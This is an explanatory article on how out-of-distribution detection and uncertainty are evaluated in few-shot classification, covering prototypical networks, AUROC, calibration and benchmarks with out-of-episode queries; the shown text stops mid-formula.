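# Evaluating out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty in few-shot learning

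## What do few-shot classification and out-of-distribution detection ask of a model?

Few-shot classification means learning to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples of each, often five and sometimes only one. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing that an input lies outside the distribution or set of classes that a model's builders meant it to handle. Both problems arise when someone has examples of some classes but expects inputs from others too. Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, give the example of science and medicine, where an expert can label a few examples but it is impractical to identify every class in a whole dataset.

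In their example, someone has a large collection of dog photographs, a few labelled "Newfoundland" and a few labelled "pug", and wants a classifier to find the rest of both breeds. Eventually the classifier receives a photograph of a Labrador. The right answer is "neither", but a standard few-shot classifier can't give that answer.

### Building an episode

Researchers test few-shot classifiers on many small, separate tasks called episodes. A common source of episodes is miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, with 600 in each of 100 classes. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first version. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used a later version with 64 classes for training, called the base classes, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Unlike an ordinary image benchmark,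 which splits the photographs of each class between training and test, this version assigns each whole class to one part of the split, so a network is tested only on classes it has not trained on.

One test episode then takes four steps:

1. Draw five of the 20 test classes at random. There are 15,504 ways to do this.
2. Draw five photographs from each of the five classes and keep their labels. These 25 photographs are the support set, and the five classes are the known classes of the episode.
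3. Draw further photographs from the same five classes and hide their labels. These are the queries. With 15 per class, there are 75.
4. Have the model label each query on the strength of the support set, and count how many labels are right.

This is a 5-way 5-shot episode. In general, an N-way K-shot episode has N classes and K labelled examples of each. A model that guesses gets 1/N of the queries right on average, which is 20% here. Over 600 such episodes, the fairly small network of Snell and colleagues averaged 68.2% accuracy. With one example per class instead of five, it averaged 49.4%.

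Few-shot classification is much harder when the classes are similar. Vinyals and colleagues also ran 5-way 1-shot episodes on the much larger ImageNet collection, testing once on 118 randomly chosen held-out classes and once on the 118 dog classes, also held out. A baseline built on Inception, a standard image network, got 87.6% on the random classes and 59.8% on the dogs. Learning breeds from a few photographs is therefore hard even without out-of-distribution images.

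Training usually has the same form as the test because, as Vinyals and colleagues put it, "test and train conditions must match". They drew episodes from the training classes, had the network use the support set to label the queries, and adjusted its weights to reduce the errors. Over many episodes, the network learned to use whatever support set it received. The match need not be exact, since Snell and colleagues got better 5-way results when they trained on 20-way episodes. They conjectured that the harder task forces the model to make finer distinctions.

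The third step above makes the assumption that matters most for OOD detection, which is that every query belongs to a class in the support set. Classification tests use such queries because each one needs a correct class. But even a score of 100% on every episode of this kind doesn't show how the model handles a query from outside those classes, such as a Labrador.

### From support set to prediction

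The prototypical network of Snell and colleagues is a simple few-shot classifier, and much of the work on unknown queries builds on it. Its one learned part is an encoder $f$, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's embedding. Each embedding is a point in space, and training should bring images of the same class close together.

For each class $n$ in the support set, the method averages the embeddings of its $K$ examples into a single point, the prototype:

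$$\mathbf{c}_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(\mathbf{x}_{n,i})$$

A query $\mathbf{x}$ goes to the class with the nearest prototype. Where probabilities are needed, the method applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, to the negative distances:

$$p(y=n \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_n))}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(-d(f(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{c}_m))}$$

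Here $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, which worked much better in their experiments than the cosine distance used in earlier work. A new episode requires no retraining, because the same encoder computes new prototypes from the new support photographs.

A toy version of the dog example shows what these formulas do with an unknown breed. The numbers are invented, and real embeddings have far more than two dimensions (the miniImageNet network had 1,600). In this 2-way 3-shot episode, the three Newfoundland photographs land at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), so their prototype is (0, 0). The three pug photographs land at (2, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 0), so their prototype is (3, 0).

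A fourth Newfoundland lands at (1, 0). Its squared distances to the two prototypes are 1 and 4, so the softmax gives "Newfoundland" a probability of about 0.95. The Labrador lands at (0, 4), far from both breeds. Its squared distances are 16 and 25, but the softmax gives "Newfoundland" a probability of about 0.9999.

So the dog that belongs to neither class gets the more confident label. Snell and colleagues expand the squared distance and show that one term, the squared length of the query's embedding, is the same for every class and drops out of the softmax. Only the difference between the squared distances affects the probabilities, so moving the Labrador to (0, 400) would not change them. The formula allows an encoder to put Labradors there, but only experiments can show whether a trained one does. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so with two breeds the larger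 is always at least one half, whatever the photograph shows.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

OOD detection usually adds a confidence score and a threshold to a classifier. Each query gets a score, which should be higher when the query belongs to a known class. The system accepts queries that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. In a few-shot task, the score depends on the support set as well as the query, because the support set defines which classes are known.

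The best-known score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the class probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for ordinary classifiers with plenty of training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged the weakness of the raw number, reporting that when they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

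In the toy episode, MSP is higher for the Labrador than for the Newfoundland, so any threshold that accepts the Newfoundland also accepts the Labrador. Scoring each image by its negated distance to the nearest prototype gives −1 for the Newfoundland and −4 for the Labrador, so a threshold of −2 correctly accepts only the Newfoundland. This is one invented case, and it is little evidence of which score is better in general.

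Few-shot tasks make out-of-distribution detection harder because the known classes change between episodes, whereas a digit classifier always has the same ten. If the next episode's support set contains Labradors but no pugs, Labradors become known and pugs unknown. *HyperMix* (Mehta, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a further tension. Five photographs cannot cover all the ways a Newfoundland can look, so a few-shot learner has to generalise well beyond them, but this also makes it more likely to classify a Labrador as a Newfoundland.

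### AUROC, pair by pair

Comparing two confidence scores at one threshold each is awkward, because every threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose an episode has two queries of known breeds and two of unknown breeds, with these scores: Newfoundland 0.9, Labrador 0.7, pug 0.6, Tibetan terrier 0.4.

| Threshold | Known queries accepted | Unknown queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
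| 0.65 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A threshold strict enough to reject the Labrador also rejects the pug. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of known queries accepted against the share of unknown queries accepted for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarises the results for all thresholds in one number.

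The area has a much plainer meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists. Take every pair that consists of one known and one unknown query. Give the pair 1 if the known query has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is the AUROC. Put differently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen known query scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half:

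$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{known}} > S_{\text{unknown}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{known}} = S_{\text{unknown}})$$

Pairing each dog in one group with each dog in the other gives four pairs. The Newfoundland scores higher than the Labrador and the Tibetan terrier, while the pug scores higher than the terrier but lower than the Labrador. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the Labrador had tied with the pug at 0.6, that pair would have counted as half, giving 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. Hanley and McNeil did the same calculation for one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, and got 2,642 points from 2,958 pairs, or 0.893. Uninformative scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold.

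AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can be overconfident on noise and still separate it from real data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave noise an average top probability of 91%, yet MSP distinguished noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because the top probabilities on real digits were mostly higher.

Unknown inputs are harder to detect when they resemble known ones. In the same paper, a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text gave an AUROC of 80% when the unknown text was tweets, but only 61% when it was weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. A Labrador among Newfoundlands is more like the weblog case because it resembles the known class. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, still call it a neglected failure when a classifier accepts, with high confidence, an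 input that is outside the known classes but close to one of them.

### Classification, rejection and calibration

People who want a classifier "to know when it doesn't know" may be asking for any of several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The oldest requirement is classification, which means labeling a Newfoundland "Newfoundland" and a pug "pug". Standard episodes measure only this. Rejection means giving no breed label to a Labrador, because its breed is not one of the known classes. Open-set recognition combines the two requirements. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) describes the usual few-shot version, in which the model is given a support set and should classify queries from the support classes and detect queries from other classes.

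A model can be good at few-shot classification and bad at out-of-distribution detection, or the reverse. The toy classifier above labels its Newfoundland correctly but wrongly accepts the Labrador. An encoder that packed Newfoundlands and pugs into one tight cluster, far from every other breed, would reject every Labrador but confuse Newfoundlands with pugs.

Calibration is the demand that stated probabilities match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

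$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

and the usual summary of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

A model can classify accurately and still be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, whereas the older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

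Good rejection does not guarantee accurate probabilities either. If the four dogs' scores changed from 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the AUROC would still be 0.75 because the order is the same, even though the two sets are very different as probabilities.

Calibration on the known classes doesn't make confidence reliable on an unknown breed such as the Labrador either. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on Newfoundlands and pugs, so that 80 of every 100 predictions at 0.8 are right. Now suppose half of the photographs show other breeds, and their confidence scores have the same distribution as those of the known breeds. Every label the classifier predicts for those photographs is wrong, so only about 40 of every 100 predictions at 0.8 are right.

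## Why was there no agreed quantitative test?

By 2017, researchers had everything they needed to test how few-shot classifiers handle unknown classes. Vinyals and colleagues had defined the episodes, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown how to evaluate a confidence score with AUROC. Combining the two only required adding some queries from classes absent from the support set. Several groups did something like this around 2019, but they built different tests, gave them different names, and often didn't cite each other.

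### What each field took for granted

Few-shot researchers tested models only on queries from the known classes, for text as well as for images. In relation classification, a model reads a sentence and names the relation between two things in it, such as a person and a birthplace. The original FewRel dataset of 2018 included only queries that expressed one of the given relations. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) object in *FewRel 2.0* that sentences expressing none of them "make up the vast majority of text".

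Accuracy on FewRel soon left little room for improvement. *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021) reports a best 5-way 1-shot accuracy of about 93.9%, against 92% for people, and *Diversity Over Quantity* (2024) presents the later "none of the above" queries as a response to results like these. On miniImageNet, 1-shot accuracy was still below 50% in much of the work described below. This may be partly why image researchers felt less need for a harder test.

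Out-of-distribution (OOD) researchers used unknown inputs, but they had plenty of known data and chose outliers that were easy to spot. Kvinge and colleagues describe a common experiment in which the detector has to find random noise or handwritten digits among the photographs of CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 training images per class. As late as 2023, Mehta and colleagues wrote that almost all recent work on OOD detection assumed a large number of examples.

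Some of the methods need that data too. One popular detector fits a mean and a covariance matrix to the embeddings of the known classes, then uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a class mean relative to the spread of the data. This requires inverting the covariance matrix. Five photographs vary around their mean in at most four directions, while the miniImageNet embeddings of Snell and colleagues have 1,600 dimensions, so a matrix estimated from one class of the support set has no inverse. Pooling five such classes gives at most 20 directions, still far too few. A researcher can use the spread of the base classes instead, but it may not suit the new ones. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) adds that standard methods often need many OOD samples for training.

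An ordinary OOD benchmark consists of two fixed sets of images, one known and one unknown, which anyone can download. A few-shot benchmark can't take that form, because the known classes change with each support set. If each episode uses five of miniImageNet's 20 test classes, the same image is known in a quarter of the possible episodes and unknown in the rest. The benchmark therefore needs a sampling rule that sets which classes unknown queries can come from and what share of all queries are unknown. Two groups that choose different rules will get different scores for the same classifier.

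A detector that flags whatever looks unlike its training data also fails here. All 20 test classes are missing from the training set, so it may flag Newfoundlands and Labradors alike. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the few-shot problem is distinct from OOD detection and needs its own methods. They could still evaluate those methods with two standard OOD metrics, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve.

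### Early demonstrations of uncertainty

Meanwhile, other researchers were trying to make few-shot learners represent uncertainty. Many started from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which learns initial weights that a few steps of gradient descent on a support set can turn into a working classifier. Probabilistic versions of MAML produce a distribution over classifiers for each support set instead of a single one, so a user can sample several and check whether their predictions agree.

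*Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) began with toy regression. Half of the tasks were straight lines and half were sine waves, and the model received five noisy points from each. Ordinary MAML produced one curve through the points, while the probabilistic version produced ten, which spread further apart where the points left more uncertainty. The resulting plot is persuasive, but later researchers can compare it with other plots only by eye.

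Finn and colleagues did get quantitative results from their test on photographs of celebrities. The positive examples in each support set shared three attributes, but the true rule used only two, so three rules fitted the examples equally well. They sampled classifiers, assigned each to the rule it fitted best, and counted how many of the three rules received at least one. They called the average of this count "coverage". MAML has a coverage of 1 by construction. Their method reached 1.94, with an accuracy of 87.8% against MAML's 89.0%. However, adding noise to MAML's gradients gave a coverage of 1.89 while accuracy fell to 84.3%, so coverage means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

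Coverage also measures uncertainty about what a class means, which is different from the uncertainty a Labrador causes. If every Newfoundland in the support set is black, the class could be "Newfoundland" or "black dog", and a good learner keeps both possibilities open. The Labrador would still be a problem even if the meaning of each class were clear.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, tested whether modelling uncertainty improved performance, but did not measure the uncertainty directly. Their method keeps several versions of the classifier, adjusts them together and averages their predictions. They compared it with an ensemble of independent MAML models and reported lower error on sine waves, higher accuracy on miniImageNet and better results on simulated robots. Their method also did better at active learning, in which the model repeatedly picks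 the image whose class probabilities are most spread out from a pool of 20 unlabelled images and receives its label. Other groups can compare accuracy, but it may rise for reasons unrelated to better uncertainty. Comparing accuracies also needs care, because Kim and colleagues describe a miniImageNet split with 24 test classes, while Snell and colleagues tested on 20.

*Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (Ravi and Beatson, 2019) came closest to the missing test. One of its experiments was a bandit problem, in which a player learns which action gives the highest reward by trying them. At each step, the player sees a point in a disc and picks one of five actions. Near the centre, the best action gives a reward of about 1.2 and the others give about 1. In the outer ring, one action gives about 50, but which one depends on the quarter of the disc. As the ring gets thinner, players have to explore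 more to find the large rewards.

Ravi and Beatson scored each player by its regret, the reward it lost compared with perfect play, as a percentage of the regret of a player who acts at random. With a thin ring and 80,000 steps, MAML's regret was 9.81% and their model's was 4.66%. With a wide ring, MAML was slightly ahead, at 0.20% against 0.22%. Other groups could reproduce the game, since Ravi and Beatson took it and its code from earlier work. But Ravi and Beatson's model chose actions by sampling from its distribution, while MAML always took the action that looked best. The difference in regret therefore depends on how each model chose actions as well as how it estimated uncertainty.

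They also plotted confidence against accuracy and reported the expected calibration error. Later work adopted this error more widely than the other early measures. *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (2019), for example, reports it in its few-shot evaluation. The calibration plots, however, used only ordinary queries from the known classes.

In their last test of uncertainty, Ravi and Beatson computed the entropy of the model's class probabilities for queries from classes outside the support set, which they called "out-of-episode examples". Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With five classes, the maximum is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. They plotted the share of these queries whose entropy fell below each value. A lower curve means fewer confident predictions on unknown classes, and theirs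 was generally lower than the curves for MAML and for Finn and colleagues' probabilistic version of it.

This plot is weak because it leaves out the known queries. A broken classifier that gave each of the five classes a probability of 20% for every photograph would always have an entropy of 1.61, so it would have the best possible curve. But it couldn't tell a Labrador from a Newfoundland, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Ravi and Beatson's model was also slightly less accurate than MAML on miniImageNet (45.0% against 47.0%), and the curves alone can't show how much of its uncertainty was specific to unknown classes. Computing the entropies of the known queries too, and then the AUROC between known and unknown queries, would have shown this.

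### The claim of 2019

In 2019, Wang, Vicol and colleagues submitted a paper on OOD detection in few-shot classification. They wrote in the abstract that nobody had studied the combination, and proposed tasks based on four few-shot datasets. A version appeared in 2020 as the workshop paper *Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*. This account relies on the public abstract of the 2019 submission and on later papers describing the work.

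According to Kvinge and colleagues, Wang and colleagues added two confidence scores to a prototypical network. One is the negated distance to the nearest prototype, as in the Labrador example. The other comes from a small neural network that learns to score how well a query matches a prototype. Wang and colleagues also found that a few-shot version of MSP performed poorly on their tasks. As far as Kvinge and colleagues know, Wang and colleagues were the first to articulate the problem.

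*One-Class Meta-Learning* (2021) credits Liu and colleagues with introducing the few-shot open-set setting in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (2020), which trains on episodes that include queries from classes absent from the support set. Kvinge and colleagues attribute the term "out-of-episode" to Wang and colleagues. Neither account mentions that Ravi and Beatson had already tested on unknown queries and used that term for them.

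The claim in the abstract is therefore too broad even for images. A narrower claim is easier to defend: Wang and colleagues were early to treat rejection as the main task on standard image datasets and to propose a set of benchmarks for it. For text, two groups published tests of the combination in the same year, so these groups may not have known about each other's work.

### Text classifiers in the same year

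*Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a practical problem at IBM. A customer building a chatbot may supply fewer than 20 example sentences for an intent, such as scheduling an appointment or ending a meeting. The chatbot still should not classify "My birthday is coming!" as either intent.

Tan and colleagues adapted the prototypical network. Its ordinary training compares a sentence's similarity to the right prototype with its similarities to the others, so nothing stops an outsider, a sentence that belongs to none of the classes, from being very similar to one of the prototypes. They therefore added an outsider from another task at each training step. Similarities ranged from 0 to 1. One penalty applied when the outsider's similarity to its nearest prototype was above 0.4, and another when a known example's similarity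 to its own prototype was below 0.8.

They measured detection with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of unknown inputs accepted equals the share of known inputs rejected. Lower is better, and random scores give about 50%.

The first test used Amazon reviews from 21 product categories, with 13 for training, four for validation and four for testing. The model had to label reviews in one category as positive or negative, given 100 labelled examples of each, and reject reviews from other categories, which made up half of the test. The ordinary prototypical network had an equal error rate of 46.5%, barely better than chance, and the adapted one had a rate of 24.0%. The adapted network was slightly worse at telling positive from negative, with an error of 9.1% compared with 7.3%. A hundred examples per class is a lot for few-shot learning, but the equal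 error rates changed little with five, to 46.4% for the ordinary network and 25.1% for the adapted one.

The second test used 42 chatbot tasks, with another 497 for training. People had labelled 29% of the test sentences as belonging to none of the chatbot's intents. Here the adapted network lowered the equal error rate only from 26.9% to 24.1%.

The second result is more informative about rejecting unknown classes. In the Amazon test, an enthusiastic review of a phone app is out of domain when the task concerns books, but it is still a positive review. The model has to notice a change of topic rather than an unknown class, and the out-of-domain examples in training also differed from the known examples by topic. Tan and colleagues give another reason for the smaller gain. Some of the chatbots served similar businesses, so sentences from one were poor out-of-domain examples for another.

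FewRel 2.0 is closer to what Wang and colleagues proposed. Gao and colleagues kept the usual episodes but drew a fixed share of the queries from test relations outside the support set. In their example, the support set contains one sentence about a date of birth and one about a place of birth, and the query is about Shakespeare's death, so the right answer is "none of the above".

Gao and colleagues tried two ways of adding a "none of the above" option. The simpler one treats it as an extra class in a prototypical network, with a prototype made from examples of other relations. Those examples are scattered across the embedding space, so their average represents none of them well. The second method, BERT-PAIR, uses the pre-trained language model BERT to score whether the query and each support sentence express the same relation. Its score for "none of the above" is high only when the query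 looks different from every class.

The table gives their 5-way 1-shot results for models that use BERT. The last column is not in their paper but follows from the other two. If a model gets a share $a$ of the known queries right and rejects a share $b$ of the unknown ones, its accuracy on an even mixture is $(a+b)/2$, so $b$ is twice that accuracy minus $a$.

| Model | Accuracy, all queries known | Accuracy, half unknown | Implied share of unknown queries rejected |
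|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, no "none" option | 80.7% | 40.6% | none |
| Prototypical network, "none" as extra class | 81.7% | 45.9% | about 10% |
| BERT-PAIR, no "none" option | 88.3% | 44.0% | none |
| BERT-PAIR with "none" option | 76.7% | 80.3% | about 84% |

A model that can't answer "none of the above" gets every unknown query wrong, so its accuracy falls by about half when half of the queries are unknown. Adding that answer as an extra class barely helps with one example per class. A model that answered "none of the above" to everything would score 50%, which is better than the prototypical network's 45.9%. With five examples per class, the extra class works much better, and the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 62%. BERT-PAIR rejects most unknown queries even with one example, but its accuracy on known queries drops by more than 11 percentage points, which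 accuracy on the mixture doesn't show.

These tests show that researchers had published numerical results on few-shot classification with rejection by the end of 2019. The results were hard to combine because Tan and colleagues reported the error at one threshold on tasks with a varying number of classes, while Gao and colleagues reported accuracy at four chosen shares of unknown queries, from 0% to 50%.

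### The same gap in 2022

Three years later, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, called the problem "seldom studied". They knew of one earlier paper on few-shot OOD intent detection, from 2020, and two on the general problem, including Wang and colleagues' paper. They cited neither FewRel 2.0 nor Tan and colleagues' work on chatbot intents with few examples.

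They also set up the test differently. The model starts from BERT and is given only a few labelled examples of one fixed set of intents, instead of being trained on many episodes. Zhan and colleagues used three datasets and treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known and the rest as unknown. In the smallest setting, two datasets had about five labelled examples per class, but the third, which contains questions from a programming site, had 30.

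A pilot study on CLINC150, a dataset of 150 chatbot intents, shows how much the choice of metric matters. With a quarter of the classes known and five examples of each, one recent detector had an accuracy of 86.5%. But about 80% of the test sentences were unknown, by the dataset's counts, so a chatbot that rejected every request would have scored about 80%. Another recent detector scored 77.9%, which is lower than rejecting every request. Zhan and colleagues themselves warn that overall accuracy may be a poor measure for the task.

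They relied on macro-F1 instead. A class's F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions for that class that are right with the share of the class's examples that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes. The detector with 86.5% accuracy had an F1 of 92.2 on the unknown class but averaged only 47.6 on the known ones, because it rejected many sentences it should have accepted. Its macro-F1 was 48.8. Zhan and colleagues raised the best macro-F1 in this setting from 53.1 to 62.2 by generating synthetic examples of the known classes.

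Macro-F1 has the opposite bias to accuracy. With about 38 known classes, all the unknown sentences together count as one class out of 39. If the same detector's F1 on unknown sentences had fallen from 92 to zero, that alone would have lowered its macro-F1 by less than three points. The measure suits a study that aims to stop a chatbot from refusing valid requests, but it would barely reflect a complete failure to reject unknown ones.

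Even a simple score like MSP would perform differently in the two chatbot studies. Zhan and colleagues rejected every sentence whose top probability was below 0.5, and MSP got a macro-F1 of 40.1 on CLINC150 in the setting with the fewest labels and known classes. Tan and colleagues used the equal error rate, which sets the threshold where the rates of the two kinds of error are equal. A classifier whose top probabilities all lay between 0.6 and 0.9 could do very well on that measure, but with a fixed threshold of 0.5 it would never reject anything.

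## How does a test with out-of-episode queries work?

From 2020 on, several groups of image researchers tested rejection by adding out-of-episode queries to the ordinary few-shot episode. These queries belong to classes that are in the dataset but not in the support set. Any group with a few-shot dataset can run the test, since it needs no new images and only one more sampling step.

### Building and scoring an episode

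Jeong, Choi and Kim (2021), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, describe a typical version. On miniImageNet it goes as follows:

1. Train an encoder on the 64 base classes, and use the 16 validation classes to choose the best version of it. This leaves 20 test classes.
2. Draw five of the 20 test classes at random. These are the known classes.
3. Draw one or five photographs from each known class and keep their labels. This is the support set.
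4. Draw 15 other photographs from each known class. These 75 are the known queries.
5. Draw five unknown classes from the 15 test classes that remain, and 15 photographs from each. These 75 are the unknown queries.
6. Give the model the support set and all 150 queries, without the queries' labels. For each query, the model returns one of the five known classes and a confidence score.
7. Compute the accuracy on the known queries, and the AUROC between the known and the unknown queries.
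8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for 600 episodes and average the results.

Only step 5 and the AUROC are new. There are 15,504 ways to choose the known classes and then 3,003 ways to choose five unknown classes from the other 15. This gives about 46.6 million combinations, not counting the choice of photographs. In each episode, the AUROC averages over 75 × 75 = 5,625 pairs, each with one known and one unknown query.

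The model never has to accept or reject a query in this test. It labels every query, including the unknown ones, but accuracy covers only the known ones. A known query with the right label counts as correct even if its confidence score is so low that any sensible threshold would reject it. *One-Class Meta-Learning* criticises an early method for only ranking queries and offering no clear way to separate known from unknown ones.

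### One photograph in both roles

With these settings, each test class is known in a quarter of the episodes, unknown in another quarter and absent from the rest. Over 600 episodes, a test photograph appears on average about four times each as a known query and an unknown one.

A test with out-of-episode queries matches how people would use a few-shot classifier. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a social network that tags faces in photographs, which should tag the user's friends and ask about anyone not on the friend list. The friend list serves as the support set, so the same face can be known for one user and unknown for another.

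Switching the roles also has a useful mathematical consequence: a score that ignores the support set can't beat chance on average. Suppose a score $s$ depends only on the photograph. Let $h(s(a), s(b))$ be the 1, ½ or 0 that a pair adds to the AUROC when $a$ is the known query and $b$ the unknown one. Now take a photograph $a$ of a Newfoundland and a photograph $b$ of a Labrador. Episodes in which Newfoundlands are known and Labradors unknown are exactly as likely as the reverse. The two scores are the same either way, so

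$$h(s(a), s(b)) + h(s(b), s(a)) = 1,$$

and the pair adds ½ on average. The same holds for every pair of photographs from different classes, so the expected AUROC is 0.5.

A benchmark with fixed sets of known and unknown images lacks this protection. If the known images are all photographs and the unknown ones are all handwritten digits, a score that separates digits from photographs has a perfect AUROC without using any known examples.

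*One-Class Meta-Learning* tested Objectosphere, a method that trains a network to give weaker features to classes it has not seen. This can work in ordinary open-set recognition, but in a few-shot test the network has not seen the known classes in training either. The AUROC was 0.55 with one example per class and 0.56 with five, barely above chance.

### Near outliers without a second dataset

The unknown images in this test come from the 15 unused test classes, whereas ordinary OOD benchmarks usually take them from another dataset. Mehta and colleagues call these images "near" outliers because they come from the same dataset as the known ones but belong to different classes. The detector therefore can't rely on differences in image size or collection method.

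Jeong and colleagues also tested their detector on unknown queries from a different dataset. The known classes came from tieredImageNet, which is similar to miniImageNet but larger, with 160 test classes. When the unknown classes also came from tieredImageNet, one version of the detector had a 5-shot AUROC of 82.0%. When they came from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the AUROC rose to 90.1%. Accuracy on known queries was 84.7% in both tests. Birds were always unknown in the second test, so a score that detected birds without using the support set could have done well.

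Unknown classes that are near in this sense can still differ in difficulty. Suppose the 20 test classes include Newfoundlands, Labradors, and 18 others such as buses and vases. When Newfoundlands are known, Labradors are among the unknown classes in only about 26% of episodes (5 in 19). Even then, the two breeds are just one of the episode's 25 pairs of a known and an unknown class. A model could therefore fail completely on this pair and still have a high average AUROC.

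The results depend heavily on the dataset. Kvinge and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet and ran the same kind of episode on several other datasets. Scoring each query by its distance to the nearest prototype gave an AUROC of 95.3% on pictures of fruit, but only 59.4% on pictures of aircraft. In both cases the unknown queries were near outliers, since they came from the same dataset as the known ones.

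### Few-shot open-set recognition

Much of the work on this test is called few-shot open-set recognition. *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, which introduced a method called PEELER, starts from ordinary open-set recognition, where a classifier has many examples of the known classes and has to reject others. It argues for combining the two fields on the grounds that a classifier with few examples is no less likely to meet an unknown class than one with many.

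Liu and colleagues call the known classes "seen" and the unknown ones "unseen". These terms can confuse readers because the network hasn't trained on either kind of class. In a few-shot episode, "seen" only means that the class has examples in the support set.

Other groups use other names for this task. Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, call it "out-of-episode detection" and list it among several new benchmarks they propose. Kvinge and colleagues prefer "out-of-support" because every query is part of the episode, even if its class is not in the support set. Mehta and colleagues call it "few-shot OOD detection".

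Open-set recognition and OOD detection are not always the same task. Liu and colleagues point out that an OOD input may belong to a known class. A photograph of a Newfoundland altered to fool the classifier is one example. In this test, though, every unknown query comes from a class outside the support set, so both names describe the same task.

The separate names have probably made it harder for researchers to find each other's work. Kvinge and colleagues compare their detectors with those of Wang, Vicol and colleagues, but don't cite PEELER or Snell and Zemel's test, both from the year before. They also don't report classification accuracy, which the open-set papers normally give alongside AUROC, so readers can't tell whether better detection comes with less accurate classification.

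### Five versions of the test

The table compares the settings in five papers. Conv4 is a small network with four convolutional layers, while the ResNets have 12 or 18 layers. CIFAR-FS divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, the same split sizes as miniImageNet. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Work | Datasets | Ways and shots | Unknown classes per episode | Known and unknown queries | Episodes | Encoder |
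|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* | miniImageNet | 5-way 1- and 5-shot; 10-way 1-shot | 5 | no count given | 600 | ResNet-18 |
| Snell and Zemel | CUB, miniImageNet and others | 5-way 5-shot | 5 | 75 and 75 | 1,000 | Conv4 |
| Jeong and colleagues | miniImageNet, tieredImageNet | 5-way 1- and 5-shot | 5 | 75 and 75 | 600 | ResNet-12 |
| Kvinge and colleagues | CIFAR-100, CUB, Omniglot | 5-way 5-shot | no number given | 40 and 40 | 1,000 | ResNet-18, starting from ImageNet weights |
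| Mehta and colleagues | CIFAR-FS, miniImageNet | 5-way 5- and 10-shot | any of the 15 remaining | 10 and 10 | 400 | ResNet-12 |

The number of queries, unknown classes and episodes matters less than it may seem. The AUROC of an episode is an average over pairs, and every pair consists of a random photograph from a random known class and another from a random unknown class. All pairs therefore have the same expected contribution. If $a$ is a random known query and $b$ a random unknown one,

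$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AUROC}] = \mathbb{E}[h(s(a), s(b))],$$

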